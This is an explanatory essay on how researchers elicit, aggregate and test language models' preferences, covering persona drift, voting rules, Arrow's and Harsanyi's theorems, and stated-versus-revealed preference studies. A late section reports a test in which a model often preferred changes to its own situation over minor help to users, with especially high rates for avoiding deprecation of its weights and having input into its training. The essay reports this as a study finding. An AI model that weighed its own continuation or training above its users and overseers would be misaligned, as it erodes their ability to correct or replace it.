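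For short answers, the model chose an action, and the researchers used TrueSkill, a rating system for team games, to estimate how much each of 301 values contributed to its choices. They treated the values behind each action as a team, so honesty's rating rose when the model chose an action with honesty on its team. For long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it most preferred. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

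The two sets of scores correlated only weakly in all five model families, though post-training modestly improved the correlation. The long answers also disagreed with one another. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments were more consistent with each other than with those that had five.

The gap between the short and long scores doesn't establish that the models value different things when they write at length, because the two scoring methods could disagree even about a perfectly consistent writer. The short score is based on which actions win, and the long score on the position of arguments. GPT-4o's labelling also adds error. The disagreement among long answers is better evidence of instability because they were all scored the same way, though some of it is noise between runs. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. In the late-report example, a researcher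 could avoid mismatched scores by asking the assistant for a letter in one version and a full memo in the other, then recording only which option it recommends.

### When an interview moves the persona

A long conversation can also move a model away from its default persona, the Assistant, without anyone asking it to play a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared a model's activations under prompts for 275 roles with its activations when it answered as itself. The average difference gave a direction that measures how close a reply is to the Assistant. They ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models. Replies stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

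Lu and colleagues infer that a reply's position depends mostly on what the user has just written, so the length of the conversation was probably not the main cause of the model's shift away from the Assistant. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist kept the model close to the Assistant, while demands that it reflect on its own processes or describe its experiences moved it away.

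This is a problem for anyone who interviews models about their wants, since most of the questions in such interviews are about the model's processes and experiences. A researcher who asks the Assistant what it wants may get an answer from some other character. The problem is less certain because Lu and colleagues measured activations and harmful replies, not preferences, and because their simulated users were pushier than a careful interviewer would be. One accused the model of "still hedging". With an open model, a researcher can track this direction during the interview and check whether the stated wants change as the model drifts.

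### Whose wants are they?

On the role-play account, a want belongs to a character, and the network that produces the character wants nothing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who works out the part during the show. Their example is the game of 20 questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, guesses for a while and gives up, and the chatbot then names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits, so it can't have settled on one at the start.

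A researcher can apply the same test to wants by asking a model what it most wants and regenerating the answer several times from the same conversation. If the answers give incompatible wants that all fit the earlier text, that text didn't come from a settled want. Consistent answers wouldn't refute the role-play account, because a model playing a well-defined character would also answer consistently. The account would gain support if the model's preferences closely matched each assigned character and none were common to all the characters. The results for Gemma's evil persona offer some support for it.

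Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing networks before post-training, which has since made one character far more likely than the rest. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They recommend understanding a conversation with an AI assistant as a conversation with that character. On this view, wants still belong to characters, but it is reasonable to try to describe the Assistant's wants with a single utility function.

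For that to work, a fit from some of the Assistant's contexts has to predict its choices in the others. In a small check, Gilg and colleagues found that utilities measured with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" had a correlation of 0.975 with those measured without a prompt. The results on news articles and Reddit posts are less encouraging, at least for close comparisons and exchange rates. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. The default persona therefore seems stable enough for researchers to attribute broad rankings to it within ordinary work, but its finer preferences may not be the same everywhere.

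A third view is that the network has preferences of its own, distinct from those of the personas it adopts. Its supporters would need to find a preference that affects real choices and persists across very different personas, including those whose prompts call for the opposite. A habit such as picking the first option wouldn't count, even if every persona had it, because it doesn't depend on what the options contain.

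Gilg and colleagues looked for one version of this. They took the part of each probe's predictions that neither the training persona nor the test persona could explain, and compared it with each persona's utilities. It most resembled the mathematician's utilities, then the Assistant's, with Aura's and the strategist's close by, so the Assistant did not stand out. This counts against a hidden Assistant under every persona. It is weaker evidence against a hidden agent that resembles none of the seven, which this comparison would probably miss.

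### Pooling only where predictions carry over

A researcher can avoid the pooling error without settling that dispute. They fit each context separately, then use each fit to predict held-out choices in every other context. The table shows invented results for an assistant in three contexts.

| Context used for the fit | Accuracy on the bare question | Accuracy in a news article | Accuracy under an evil persona |
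| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare question | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| News article | 90% | 91% | 43% |
| Evil persona | 40% | 42% | 90% |

The standard of comparison for each column is the accuracy of the fit from that same context. The bare-question fit predicts 90% of choices in news articles and the news fit predicts 91%, so pooling those two contexts loses little accuracy. Neither fit works for the evil persona, and adding its answers would make both less accurate.

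Every context needs the same questions and a similar number of answers, because a fit from less data will look worse for that reason alone. The researcher should report accuracy by subject and for close pairs, because agreement about asteroids and kayaks can otherwise hide disagreement about human lives. Every pair of contexts in a pool has to pass the test, because small differences can add up. The fit from the first context may predict answers in the second, and the fit from the second may predict answers in the third, even though the fit from the first predicts the third badly.

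Accuracy measures only whether a fit gets the order of the preferences right, so a fit can score well in a new context and still get their strength wrong. In that case, the researcher can pool the contexts to rank the options but should report any exchange rates separately for each context.

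## Resolving conflicts between wants

At a cut-off of 6, no option lets the assistant with the late report finish on time (T), be honest (H) and avoid harm (S). To combine these wants into a single goal, a researcher needs a rule that turns them into one ranking. Most candidate rules come from social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on the subject, gives the example of an AI assistant combining a family's preferences to plan a vacation. To apply the same rules to one agent, we treat each want as one family member's preferences.

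The table repeats the invented scores for delivering the report with a brief note (P), delivering it without the doubtful part (Q) and holding it (R), and shows four ways to combine them.

| Option | T | H | S | Sum | Lowest score | Borda points | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 160 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 150 |
| R | 1 | 7 | 9 | 17 | 1 | 4 | 63 |

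Each option wins under at least one defensible rule. P has the highest sum and product, Q has the highest minimum score, and R has the most Borda points. R also wins if honesty takes strict priority.

### What each rule needs and how it fails

A weighted sum multiplies each want's scores by a weight and adds the results. The weights must put the wants on a common scale, and equal weights are as much a choice as any others. If harm avoidance has a weight of w and the other two wants have a weight of 1, P scores 14 + 4w and R scores 8 + 9w, so R overtakes P once w is above 1.2. Doubling the harm-avoidance scores has the same effect as setting w to 2. P then scores 22, Q scores 21 and R scores 26, so the assistant holds the report.

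A weighted sum can also keep a compromise such as Q from ranking first. Q comes first only under rather odd weights, such as 1 for the task, 3 for honesty and 0 for harm. If Q's honesty score were 5 instead of 6, no set of non-negative weights would put it first, even though its lowest score would still be higher than the lowest score of either other option.

Strict priority ranks the options by the most important want and uses the next want only to break ties. With honesty first, R wins by 7 to 6. The rule needs only an order of importance, but it lets a tiny difference in honesty outweigh any amount of harm. Counting small differences as ties is the natural fix, but it can produce a cycle. Suppose the assistant ignores differences in honesty of 2 points or less and decides by punctuality instead. It then prefers P to Q and Q to R on punctuality, but R to P on honesty, because their honesty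 scores of 7 and 4 differ by more than 2 points.

The best-worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest, which is Q. It suits someone who thinks no want should be very poorly satisfied. The rule requires scores to be comparable across wants, so a 4 for honesty must be worse than a 5 for harm avoidance. Adding 5 to every punctuality score doesn't change how the options compare on punctuality, but it raises R's lowest score from 1 to 6, so R wins. Only the lowest score counts, so P would lose to Q however punctual it was.

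Rank voting uses only the order of the options under each want, so it works with forced-choice answers, which don't supply scores. In the Borda count, the best option under each want gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. The drawback is that every step in rank counts the same, even though P scores 5 points higher than Q on punctuality and R scores only 1 point higher than Q on honesty.

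The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the researcher adds two copies of Q with untidy formatting, each slightly worse than Q on every want but ranked the same way against P and R. With five options, the points now run from 4 to 0, and the totals are 9 for Q, 8 for R and 4 for P. Adding the untidy copies makes Q the winner, even though nobody would choose them. This is a serious weakness when the researcher writes the list.

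The Nash product comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Doubling the harm scale doubles every product, to 320, 300 and 126, so the ranking stays the same. The rule therefore seems not to need a common scale, but its ranking depends heavily on where each scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every punctuality score puts Q first, and adding 3 puts R first. When two people bargain, the natural zero is what happens if they walk away, but the assistant's wants have no equally clear starting point. If the assistant does nothing, the report stays unsent, which is close to choosing R.

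The number of wants on the list also affects the result. Suppose an interview produces two wants, to avoid harming the reader and to avoid harming the public, each with the scores S had. The sum is now highest for R, and the Nash product is highest for Q, at 750 against 640 for P and 567 for R. Both methods would count harm twice if a model talked about it in two ways.

The method therefore partly determines the goal. The central thesis of Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* is that every technical choice in learning preferences is a value choice about fairness. The same applies to combining one model's wants. A researcher who says that the assistant's goal favours P should add that this result came from weighting three 10-point scales equally, and that any harm weight above 1.2 would have put R ahead.

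### Asking the model to decide

Another way to resolve a conflict is to describe it to the model, let it reason, and take its answer as the ranking. This needs no scores or weights, and the answer is more plausibly the model's own than a total from someone else's formula.

Anthropic gives an example of such reasoning in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to choose between developing a low-cost water filter and an immersive art experience about how a non-human animal senses the world. It recognised that the filter was more useful but chose the art, which it called "genuinely captivating". Anyone who had given usefulness more weight would have predicted the model's choice incorrectly.

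A model's answer may depend on how the question describes the conflict. It could decide differently if the prompt opens with the deadline than if it opens with the reader's safety. Reasoning about the question can also create a preference the model didn't have before. The researcher should therefore repeat the case in fresh conversations, with the facts in a different order. If the model delays the report past the deadline in six runs out of ten, reflection hasn't settled the conflict, and a researcher who adopts the majority answer is imposing another rule.

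It also helps to ask the model for a general policy, such as when a doubtful figure justifies missing a deadline, and compare it with the model's decisions in particular cases. If the two conflict, the researcher has to choose between them.

### Arrow's theorem within one agent

None of the failures of rank voting comes from a poor choice of voting rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has some such defect. His theorem covers rules that turn two or more rankings of at least three options into one. Applied to wants, it says that no such rule can do all of the following:

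- give a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of rankings;
- rank A above B whenever every want does;
- rank A against B using only how each want orders those two;
- avoid letting one want decide every comparison on which it isn't neutral.

Borda's method breaks the condition that a comparison use only the two options being compared, as the untidy copies of Q showed. Strict priority lets one want override all the others. Deciding each pair by a majority of the wants can produce a cycle. For example, suppose Q now means openly removing a section that contains a safety warning. Q could then be both the most honest option and the most harmful.

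| Want | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finish the task (T) | P | Q | R |
| Be honest (H) | Q | R | P |
| Avoid harm (S) | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on punctuality and harm, Q beats R on punctuality and honesty, and R beats P on honesty and harm. Each want has a consistent ranking, but majority rule ranks P above Q, Q above R and R above P.

The mathematician Kenneth May reported in 1954 that some people choose this way. He asked 62 students to compare, two at a time, three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students gave answers that formed a cycle, all in the same direction. Picking whichever partner was better on two of the three counts would produce that cycle. In 1991 the philosopher Gregory Kavka used similar reasoning to challenge the idea that individual choice is less problematic than collective choice.

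Under the theorem, a model with several wants can still have preferences without cycles. With the original scores, for example, majority voting ranks R first, then Q, then P. But users will bring a model many different options, so a rule that works only for some combinations of rankings isn't much use.

The ban on giving one want the final say is easier to drop. The people a dictator overrides may have a complaint, but a desire to be punctual can't be treated unfairly, because it isn't a person. Plenty of users would also be happy with an assistant that always put honesty first.

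One can also drop Arrow's assumption that the rule receives only rankings. If the strengths of different wants are comparable, the rule can add them up. Amartya Sen showed that it isn't enough for each want to have its own cardinal scale. The scales also need something in common, such as comparable units for a sum or comparable levels for the best worst case. (The Nash product uses meaningful zeros instead.)

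### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the weighted sum in 1955. Suppose each want ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the assistant's overall preferences satisfy them as well. Suppose also that the assistant is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every want is. Harsanyi proved that the overall utility must then have this form:

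u(x) = a·u_T(x) + b·u_H(x) + c·u_S(x) + d

Here a, b and c are weights and d is a constant. If the assistant also prefers any lottery that is better for one want and no worse for the others, we can choose weights that are all positive.

A coin toss between P and R shows how the other rules conflict with these conditions. If we treat the scores as the wants' utilities, the toss has expected scores of 5.5 for punctuality, 5.5 for honesty and 6.5 for harm avoidance. Its lowest expected score beats Q's lowest score of 5, and the product of its expected scores, about 197, beats P's 160. Under either rule, the assistant would prefer the toss to any single option, but under the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, a toss can't be better than both of its outcomes. The sum gives the toss 17.5, halfway between the totals for P and R.

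One could instead calculate the product separately for P and R and then average the two products, which gives 111.5. But the assistant would then choose an option that scored 5 on every want, with a product of 125, over the toss, even though the toss is better for all three wants.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. P ranks first with a harm weight of 1 and R with a harm weight of 2, and both weights satisfy every condition. The assistant's choices between whole options can narrow the range. If it reliably holds the report rather than delivering it with a note, and the other two weights are 1, the harm weight must be above 1.2. The weighted sum then summarises an overall preference the assistant already had. If the assistant has no settled preference between P and R, the theorem doesn't provide one, and whoever picks the weights decides which ranks first.

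### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out a programme for building one utility function from everything a person wants at a given moment. He starts from partial preferences, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)", which compare situations within a person's mental model of them and hold everything else constant. Each has a weight for its strength. He proposes collecting them by asking short hypothetical questions, because long questions could change the person's views or create new ones.

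Partial preferences proved hard to define. Armstrong's first version compared two worlds that differ in certain foreground variables and share the same background, much like Wellman and Doyle's "other things equal" goals. He lists this version in *Toy model piece #4* as one of two failed attempts. It compared only two fixed values, so it couldn't express a want such as "the more people smile, the better".

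The next step is to group similar partial preferences, extend each group so that it ranks all possible worlds by its own narrow criterion, and combine the rankings. Armstrong first planned to put the preferences on a common scale and add them, but *Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* explains why this fails. Suppose someone prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, each with strength 1. The winner of each comparison gains half a point and the loser loses half a point, so A and B both total 1 point, even though the person prefers A to B.

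| Outcome | Adding points | Least-squares fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −0.67 |
| D | −0.5 | −1 |
| E | −0.5 | −1 |

Adding points ties A and B, although the person prefers A, because B wins more comparisons. If B also beat another option, F, it would overtake A. Armstrong's replacement uses least squares, as in HodgeRank, to find the utilities whose differences are closest to the stated strengths, and this ranks A above B. The difference between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the direct strength of 1 and the 2 implied by adding the strengths of A over B and B over C.

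The same fit handles circular preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all with strength 1, the three outcomes get equal utilities, so the synthesis treats the person as indifferent. That may be a sensible way to act on the preferences, but the size of the leftover cycle should still be recorded, because having circular preferences is different from not caring.

Outcomes are harder to handle when no chain of comparisons connects them. Armstrong simply stipulates that each unconnected group has the same average utility. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tries the method on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has preferences about where on a conveyor belt a blue egg is, but none that compare the belt with anywhere else. The stipulation therefore gives some positions on the belt a positive value, although intuitively a blue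 egg on the belt should never count as a gain.

A model's wants could easily have the same gap. An interviewer might ask the model to rank several limits on its memory and, separately, several injuries to users. If both lists were given the same average score, a middling memory limit would count as being as bad as a middling injury, even though the model never compared the two.

Preferences about preferences change the weights of other preferences. The robot wants only the preferences that involve bins to matter, and this preference is strong enough to remove the conveyor-belt preferences altogether. It also wants to treat eggs and cubes symmetrically, but this weaker preference only brings their weights closer together. Another lowers the weight of any partial preference whose strength varies with how the question is phrased. To avoid circularity, each preference about preferences can apply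 only to preferences at a lower level. Armstrong leaves open how to handle a preference that refers to itself, such as a wish to give less weight to all simple preferences about preferences.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that Armstrong's scheme has too many hand-designed parts, and that people are unreliable judges of how to combine their own preferences. The second objection is probably more serious for language models, because a model asked how to weigh its wants may give a plausible principle in one conversation and a different one in the next. A researcher should check that the model gives the same principle across conversations before using it to set any weights.

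Armstrong designed the programme for humans, but parts of it are easier to carry out on a model. Asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents earlier questions from influencing the answer, which is impossible with a person. Measuring how much an answer varies between phrasings also takes little effort.

Other parts of Armstrong's approach apply less well to language models. He defines preferences by the mental models in which people hold them, and the direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma is not a model of a situation. He also uses a single weight for both how much better one outcome is than another and how much it matters to rank them correctly. He thinks the two generally go together in humans but could diverge in other agents. A language model might always pick the tidier of two nearly identical reports even though little is at stake, and the comparison would then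 get too much weight because the choice is so consistent. And if a model's preferences about its preferences come from its developer's training documents, the developer is setting the weights.

Armstrong chose a utility function partly because he expects it to be more stable than other kinds of preference in an agent that can modify itself. This is a reason to build a utility function for a future AI, but it isn't evidence that a current model has one. Armstrong says explicitly that his method constructs the function rather than discovering it.

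Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) proposes combining the goals and beliefs of a whole population in one step. The method searches for a set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, well supported by evidence and similar on average to what the population holds. It leaves many settings open, including how to weight these criteria, which Goertzel acknowledges and considers an advantage. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, he clarified in 2012 that he meant a conceptual blend of different values, which readers had mistaken for an average.

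Goertzel observed that when he repaired inconsistent beliefs in a reasoning program one at a time, he sometimes ended up far from the original set, even when a consistent set existed close by. Removing contradictions from a model's wants one by one carries the same risk, so it is better to compare fully consistent versions of the list with the original.

### Leaving some options unranked

A researcher can also leave some conflicts unresolved by using a set of utility functions instead of a single one. They then rank A above B only if every function in the set puts A at least as high as B and at least one puts it higher. In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that such a set can represent any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms except completeness, given a suitable form of continuity.

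If the set contains one function for each of the assistant's wants, it ranks nothing, because in every pair of options, each option is better for at least one want. A narrower set can rank some options. Suppose the researcher is confident only that harm avoidance deserves between one and two times the weight of each other want. P and R both beat Q throughout that range, but each beats the other in part of it. The assistant can then rule out Q, removing the doubtful part, which the best-worst-case rule would have chosen, and ask its user whether to deliver or hold the report.

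Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many human choices can't be described accurately on a single scale. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may not prefer either option to the other, yet not consider them equally good. The researchers propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, then trades the values off where they can, and finally acts on a ranking that may be incomplete. Unlike a list of utilities, this model records how the person made each trade-off.

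The assistant has to do something with the report, so any single choice it makes will look like a preference. Repeating the choice with one option made slightly better can still distinguish a gap in its preferences from indifference.

Another reply is that there may be one correct set of weights that the researcher doesn't know. A range of weights could reflect either this ignorance or incomplete preferences, but further questions should narrow the range if the cause is ignorance. If the model's answers stay unsettled however many questions the researcher asks, incomplete preferences become the better explanation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and say that any practical alternative should be compact too.

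John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) explains how an agent with incomplete preferences could still act sensibly. He models it as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change. Suppose the assistant has one subagent for each want. If the default is to send the report with a note, the punctuality subagent vetoes holding it. If the default is to hold the report, the honesty and harm subagents veto sending it. The assistant's behaviour depends on where it starts, which no single utility function over the three options explains. A researcher could test for this by offering a model the same two options with the default reversed, though a habit of leaving things alone would give the same result.

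Wentworth and David Lorell later argued, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), that such a committee has a reason to complete its preferences. Suppose one report has a serious possible error and an unimportant deadline, and goes out by default. Another has a trivial error and an urgent deadline, and stays on hold by default. A subagent would veto holding the first report or sending the second if either change were proposed alone, but all three subagents would gain from agreeing in advance to do both. If the subagents can make every agreement of this kind, including ones that involve a coin toss, their joint policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. This applies to a language model only as far as something inside it could make and keep such agreements, which nobody has shown. Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences involve a related issue about series of choices.

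### How Mythos Preview traded its own interests against its users'

Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview handled a conflict between wants. In interviews, the model had suggested changes to its own situation, such as having input into its training. Anthropic had trained it to be helpful and harmless, but hadn't directly trained it to want these changes. Anthropic wanted to know how much the suggestions mattered to the model and whether any of them would override the trained values, which would be a safety concern.

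For each suggestion, the researchers wrote a scenario in which Anthropic makes the change, and rephrased it six times. They then asked the model to choose between these and scenarios in which Claude helps someone or refuses a harmful request. The helping and refusing scenarios had three levels of importance. At the lowest level, Claude saves a user several hours or refuses a request for something like an insulting message.

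When the prompt mentioned Anthropic's welfare team, Mythos Preview chose a change to its own situation over giving minor help 83% of the time, compared with 80% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview chose the change only 12% of the time when the alternative was avoiding a minor harm, and the models ranged from 8% to 20%.

This pattern rules out strict priority for helpfulness. Harm avoidance comes much closer to having priority. 8% of the model's answers went against its own majority, so noise could account for much of the 12%. In log-odds, the average change ranks 1.6 above minor help and 2.0 below avoiding minor harm.

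The position between the two depends heavily on the prompt. Without the welfare team in the prompt, the share that chose the change over minor help fell to 59%, or 0.4 in log-odds. Another version of the prompt added that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The card also gives a figure of 91% for the welfare-team prompt, which probably belongs to this version, because the shares rise across the three prompts from 47% to 80% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and from 40% to 45% to 57% for Sonnet 4.6. The three models ranked in the same order under every prompt, so the test is better evidence for comparisons between models than for any particular exchange rate.

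Even those comparisons need some care, because Mythos Preview suggested every change on the list. A list drawn from Sonnet's interviews might have raised Sonnet's share. The 83% also isn't strong evidence of selfishness, because a lasting change to how Anthropic treats its models could reasonably outweigh a few hours of one user's time.

The average also combines changes that the models chose at very different rates. Across the five models tested, they chose forming lasting relationships over minor help 88% of the time, and avoiding manipulation of their internal features 87% of the time. They chose avoiding the end of the current conversation only 27% of the time, and being able to end interactions 23% of the time. Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models on the deprecation of its weights, where its rate was 55 percentage points higher, and on having input into its deployment (54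 points) and training (45 points). A single weight for "the model's own welfare" would predict these choices badly, so a researcher would need a separate weight for each change.

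## Comparing the stated wants with what the model does

A single ranking of a model's wants summarizes its answers to questions. To check whether the ranking also describes behaviour, the researcher fits a goal to the model's answers, uses it to predict what the model will do in another situation, and compares the prediction with what the model does. Suppose the assistant says it would rather hold a doubtful report until someone has checked it (R) than deliver it on time with a brief note (P). The researcher could give it 100 reports to finish, plant an error in 50 of them, and count how many it holds. If it holds 40 of the 50 faulty reports but also 38 of the 50 sound ones, the prediction has not succeeded, because the assistant holds most reports whether or not they contain an error.

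A model's behaviour is usually harder to predict from its stated wants when the situation is less like the questions it was asked. Held-out choices are the easiest to predict because they have the same format as the answers used in the fit. Researchers have also tried to predict a model's choices in concrete scenarios, the tasks it picks, the advice it gives users, and how well it works when good work would bring about an outcome it prefers. A correct prediction on a question close to the original may only show that the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded.

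### General principles and concrete cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions, such as whether employees should be paid according to how much they contribute, and followed each with several concrete cases. They used ten paraphrases of each general question to estimate how often a model favoured a principle, then compared this figure with how often the model chose the option that matched the principle in the cases. The average difference was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

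GPT-4.1 agreed that contribution should count towards pay. In one case, a colleague who contributes 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses, and GPT-4.1 said he does so to maximise his pay. When the prompt put GPT-4.1 in the colleague's position, it chose the other explanation, that performance is hard to measure.

Not all of the differences are contradictions. GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one life to save five, but it would not steer a car into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from its stated principle, but someone can consistently accept the first trade and reject the second, and there was nothing about two deaths in the general question. Another general question was about whether people put looks above money when choosing a partner, not about what the model wants. In the matching cases, the model was told that it was Peter or Kate and asked whom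 it liked. Lydia Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, objects to casting the model as a person in this way. Nottingham also writes in *Lit review stated vs revealed preferences* that it is unfair to count a choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias.

Part of the average difference is also noise, because random variation tends to increase an absolute difference. Gu and colleagues also report KL divergence, which was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini, and conclude that context affects GPT's underlying principles more deeply. But KL divergence is calculated from the same choice frequencies, so it can't measure anything deeper than they do. It gives more weight to changes that start from near-certainty. A 19-point fall from 99% to 80% scores 0.43, while one from 60% to 41% scores only 0.07.

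The study still shows that a model's answer to a general question can be a poor guide to its answer in a particular case. It shows less about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Gu and colleagues left out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions on average. Claude did choose in concrete cases, so the forced format left out something about its general answers that the comparison needed.

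### How neutral answers change the agreement

*Mind the Gap* examined this problem with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The researchers got a stated ranking by asking each model to compare the values two at a time. They got a second ranking by having each model choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas and crediting the values each chosen action served. They call the second ranking revealed, although the dilemmas were hypothetical. They ran the comparison with and without two neutral answers, "equal preference" and "depends".

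| Stated comparisons | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models, rising from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The second row differs from the first because the researchers leave neutral answers out of the rankings, not because the models became more consistent. The second row uses only the comparisons in which a model stated a preference. Those are probably its strongest preferences, which are more likely to hold when the setting changes. Leaving out neutral answers is useful for prediction, as long as the researcher reports how many comparisons remain. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the stated comparisons, depending on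 the model. The 16 values form 120 pairs. If a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, which is too few to connect all 16 values in one ranking because that takes at least 15.

The third row is easy to misread because the correlation leaves out neutral answers. If a model says "it depends" about truthfulness and privacy in general, and says so again when a dilemma sets one against the other, its answers match, but the correlation uses only the few remaining choices. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence that the model's choices conflict with its statements. Reporting the share of neutral answers in each setting, and the agreement on pairs where the model chose a side both times, would help distinguish conflict from neutrality.

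The format also affects comparisons between models. Across the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models showed better agreement in the second row (a rank correlation of 0.58), but there was no clear relationship in the other two. Only one of the three protocols therefore supports the claim that more capable models act more consistently.

The researchers then put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt and repeated the dilemmas. This rarely improved the agreement between ranking and choices, and consistently reduced it for Claude models. If the stated ranking guided the choices, a reminder of it should at least do no harm. But a ranking of 16 values doesn't specify how much privacy would justify a small lie, and most of the dilemmas depend on trade-offs like that. *Mind the Gap* cites earlier work in which such prompts helped much more with three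 values than with six.

### Choosing what to do

Watching a model pick a task and then do it gives better evidence of what it wants than asking it about a hypothetical case. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, built a virtual environment for this purpose and tested Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7. They first asked each model, in separate conversations, what it would most like to discuss or work on. When the question said they could select anything, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both mentioned consciousness most often. When it offered "complete freedom" instead, Opus 4 mentioned understanding most often.

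The environment had four rooms off a hallway, each with 20 letters for the model to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, one had coding problems, one had repetitive chores and one had criticism of the model. The researchers shuffled the rooms between sessions and began each session with a tour, so that the model knew what it was choosing between. In a third of the sessions it explored freely. In the others, prices or rewards appeared after it had read four letters:

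| Room | Price of entry | Reward for entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated interests | 20 coins | 2 coins |
| Coding problems | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Repetitive chores | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Criticism | 2 coins | 20 coins |

When the model had to pay to enter rooms, it had 200 coins, enough for ten visits to its favourite kind of room. When it was paid to enter them instead, it gave up 18 coins each time it chose that room over the one with criticism. Over 90 sessions, Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between the models' stated preferences and their choices, although the agreement was much clearer for some models and conditions than for others.

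They argue that several independent measures that agree across many conditions most likely measure the same thing. Separate conversations help here, but the letters about the model's interests were also open-ended, and a model might prefer open-ended conversation whatever the topic. Adding a fifth room with letters about another model's favourite topics would test this. It also isn't clear how much a model values coins, especially in the sessions where rooms paid. If it values them little, ignoring a reward doesn't show a strong preference.

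*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models' reports of how motivated they were by a task predicted which task they chose. A reader raised this result in a comment on Christopher Ackerman's post *Do LLMs have desires*, which had reported the opposite kind of finding about rewards. Ackerman replied that when a model reports liking a task, it may be predicting how well it will do. A researcher could test this by also asking the model what score it expects, then seeing whether the expected score or the reported liking better predicts its choice.

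Agreement can also disappear when the choice depends on someone else. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models give to a partner's payoff and to the environment, once from standard one-off decisions and once from strategic games. Both weights were lower in the games, substantially so for the environment. The models gave inequality almost no weight in either setting. The lower weights in the games may reflect a change in what the models were pursuing, but a player can also make a selfish-looking move because it misjudges the game or expects the worst of its partner, so the weights have to be estimated together with a model of the mistakes.

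The same issue comes up whenever a researcher uses decisions to infer how bad the decision-maker considers each kind of mistake. Suppose holding a sound report does 1 unit of harm and delivering a faulty one does k units. If the assistant thinks the chance of an error is p, the expected harm is 1 − p from holding and pk from delivering, so it should hold the report when p is above 1/(1 + k). An assistant that says delivering a faulty report is 20 times as bad as holding a sound one should hold whenever it thinks the chance of an error is above about 5%.

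Suppose the assistant holds a report only when it puts the chance of an error at 20% or more. Its decisions then imply that k is 4, a fifth of what it said. But the assistant might report chances that are too high, and act as if the chance were 5% when it says 20%. In that case k is 19, and its behaviour fits its stated want almost exactly. Without knowing what the assistant believes, we can't tell whether it overstated its concern about errors or the chance of an error.

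### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute. They first gave each model every pair from a list of 72 entities that a user might donate to, and asked which of the two it preferred. They also asked each model to rank 36 of the entities directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

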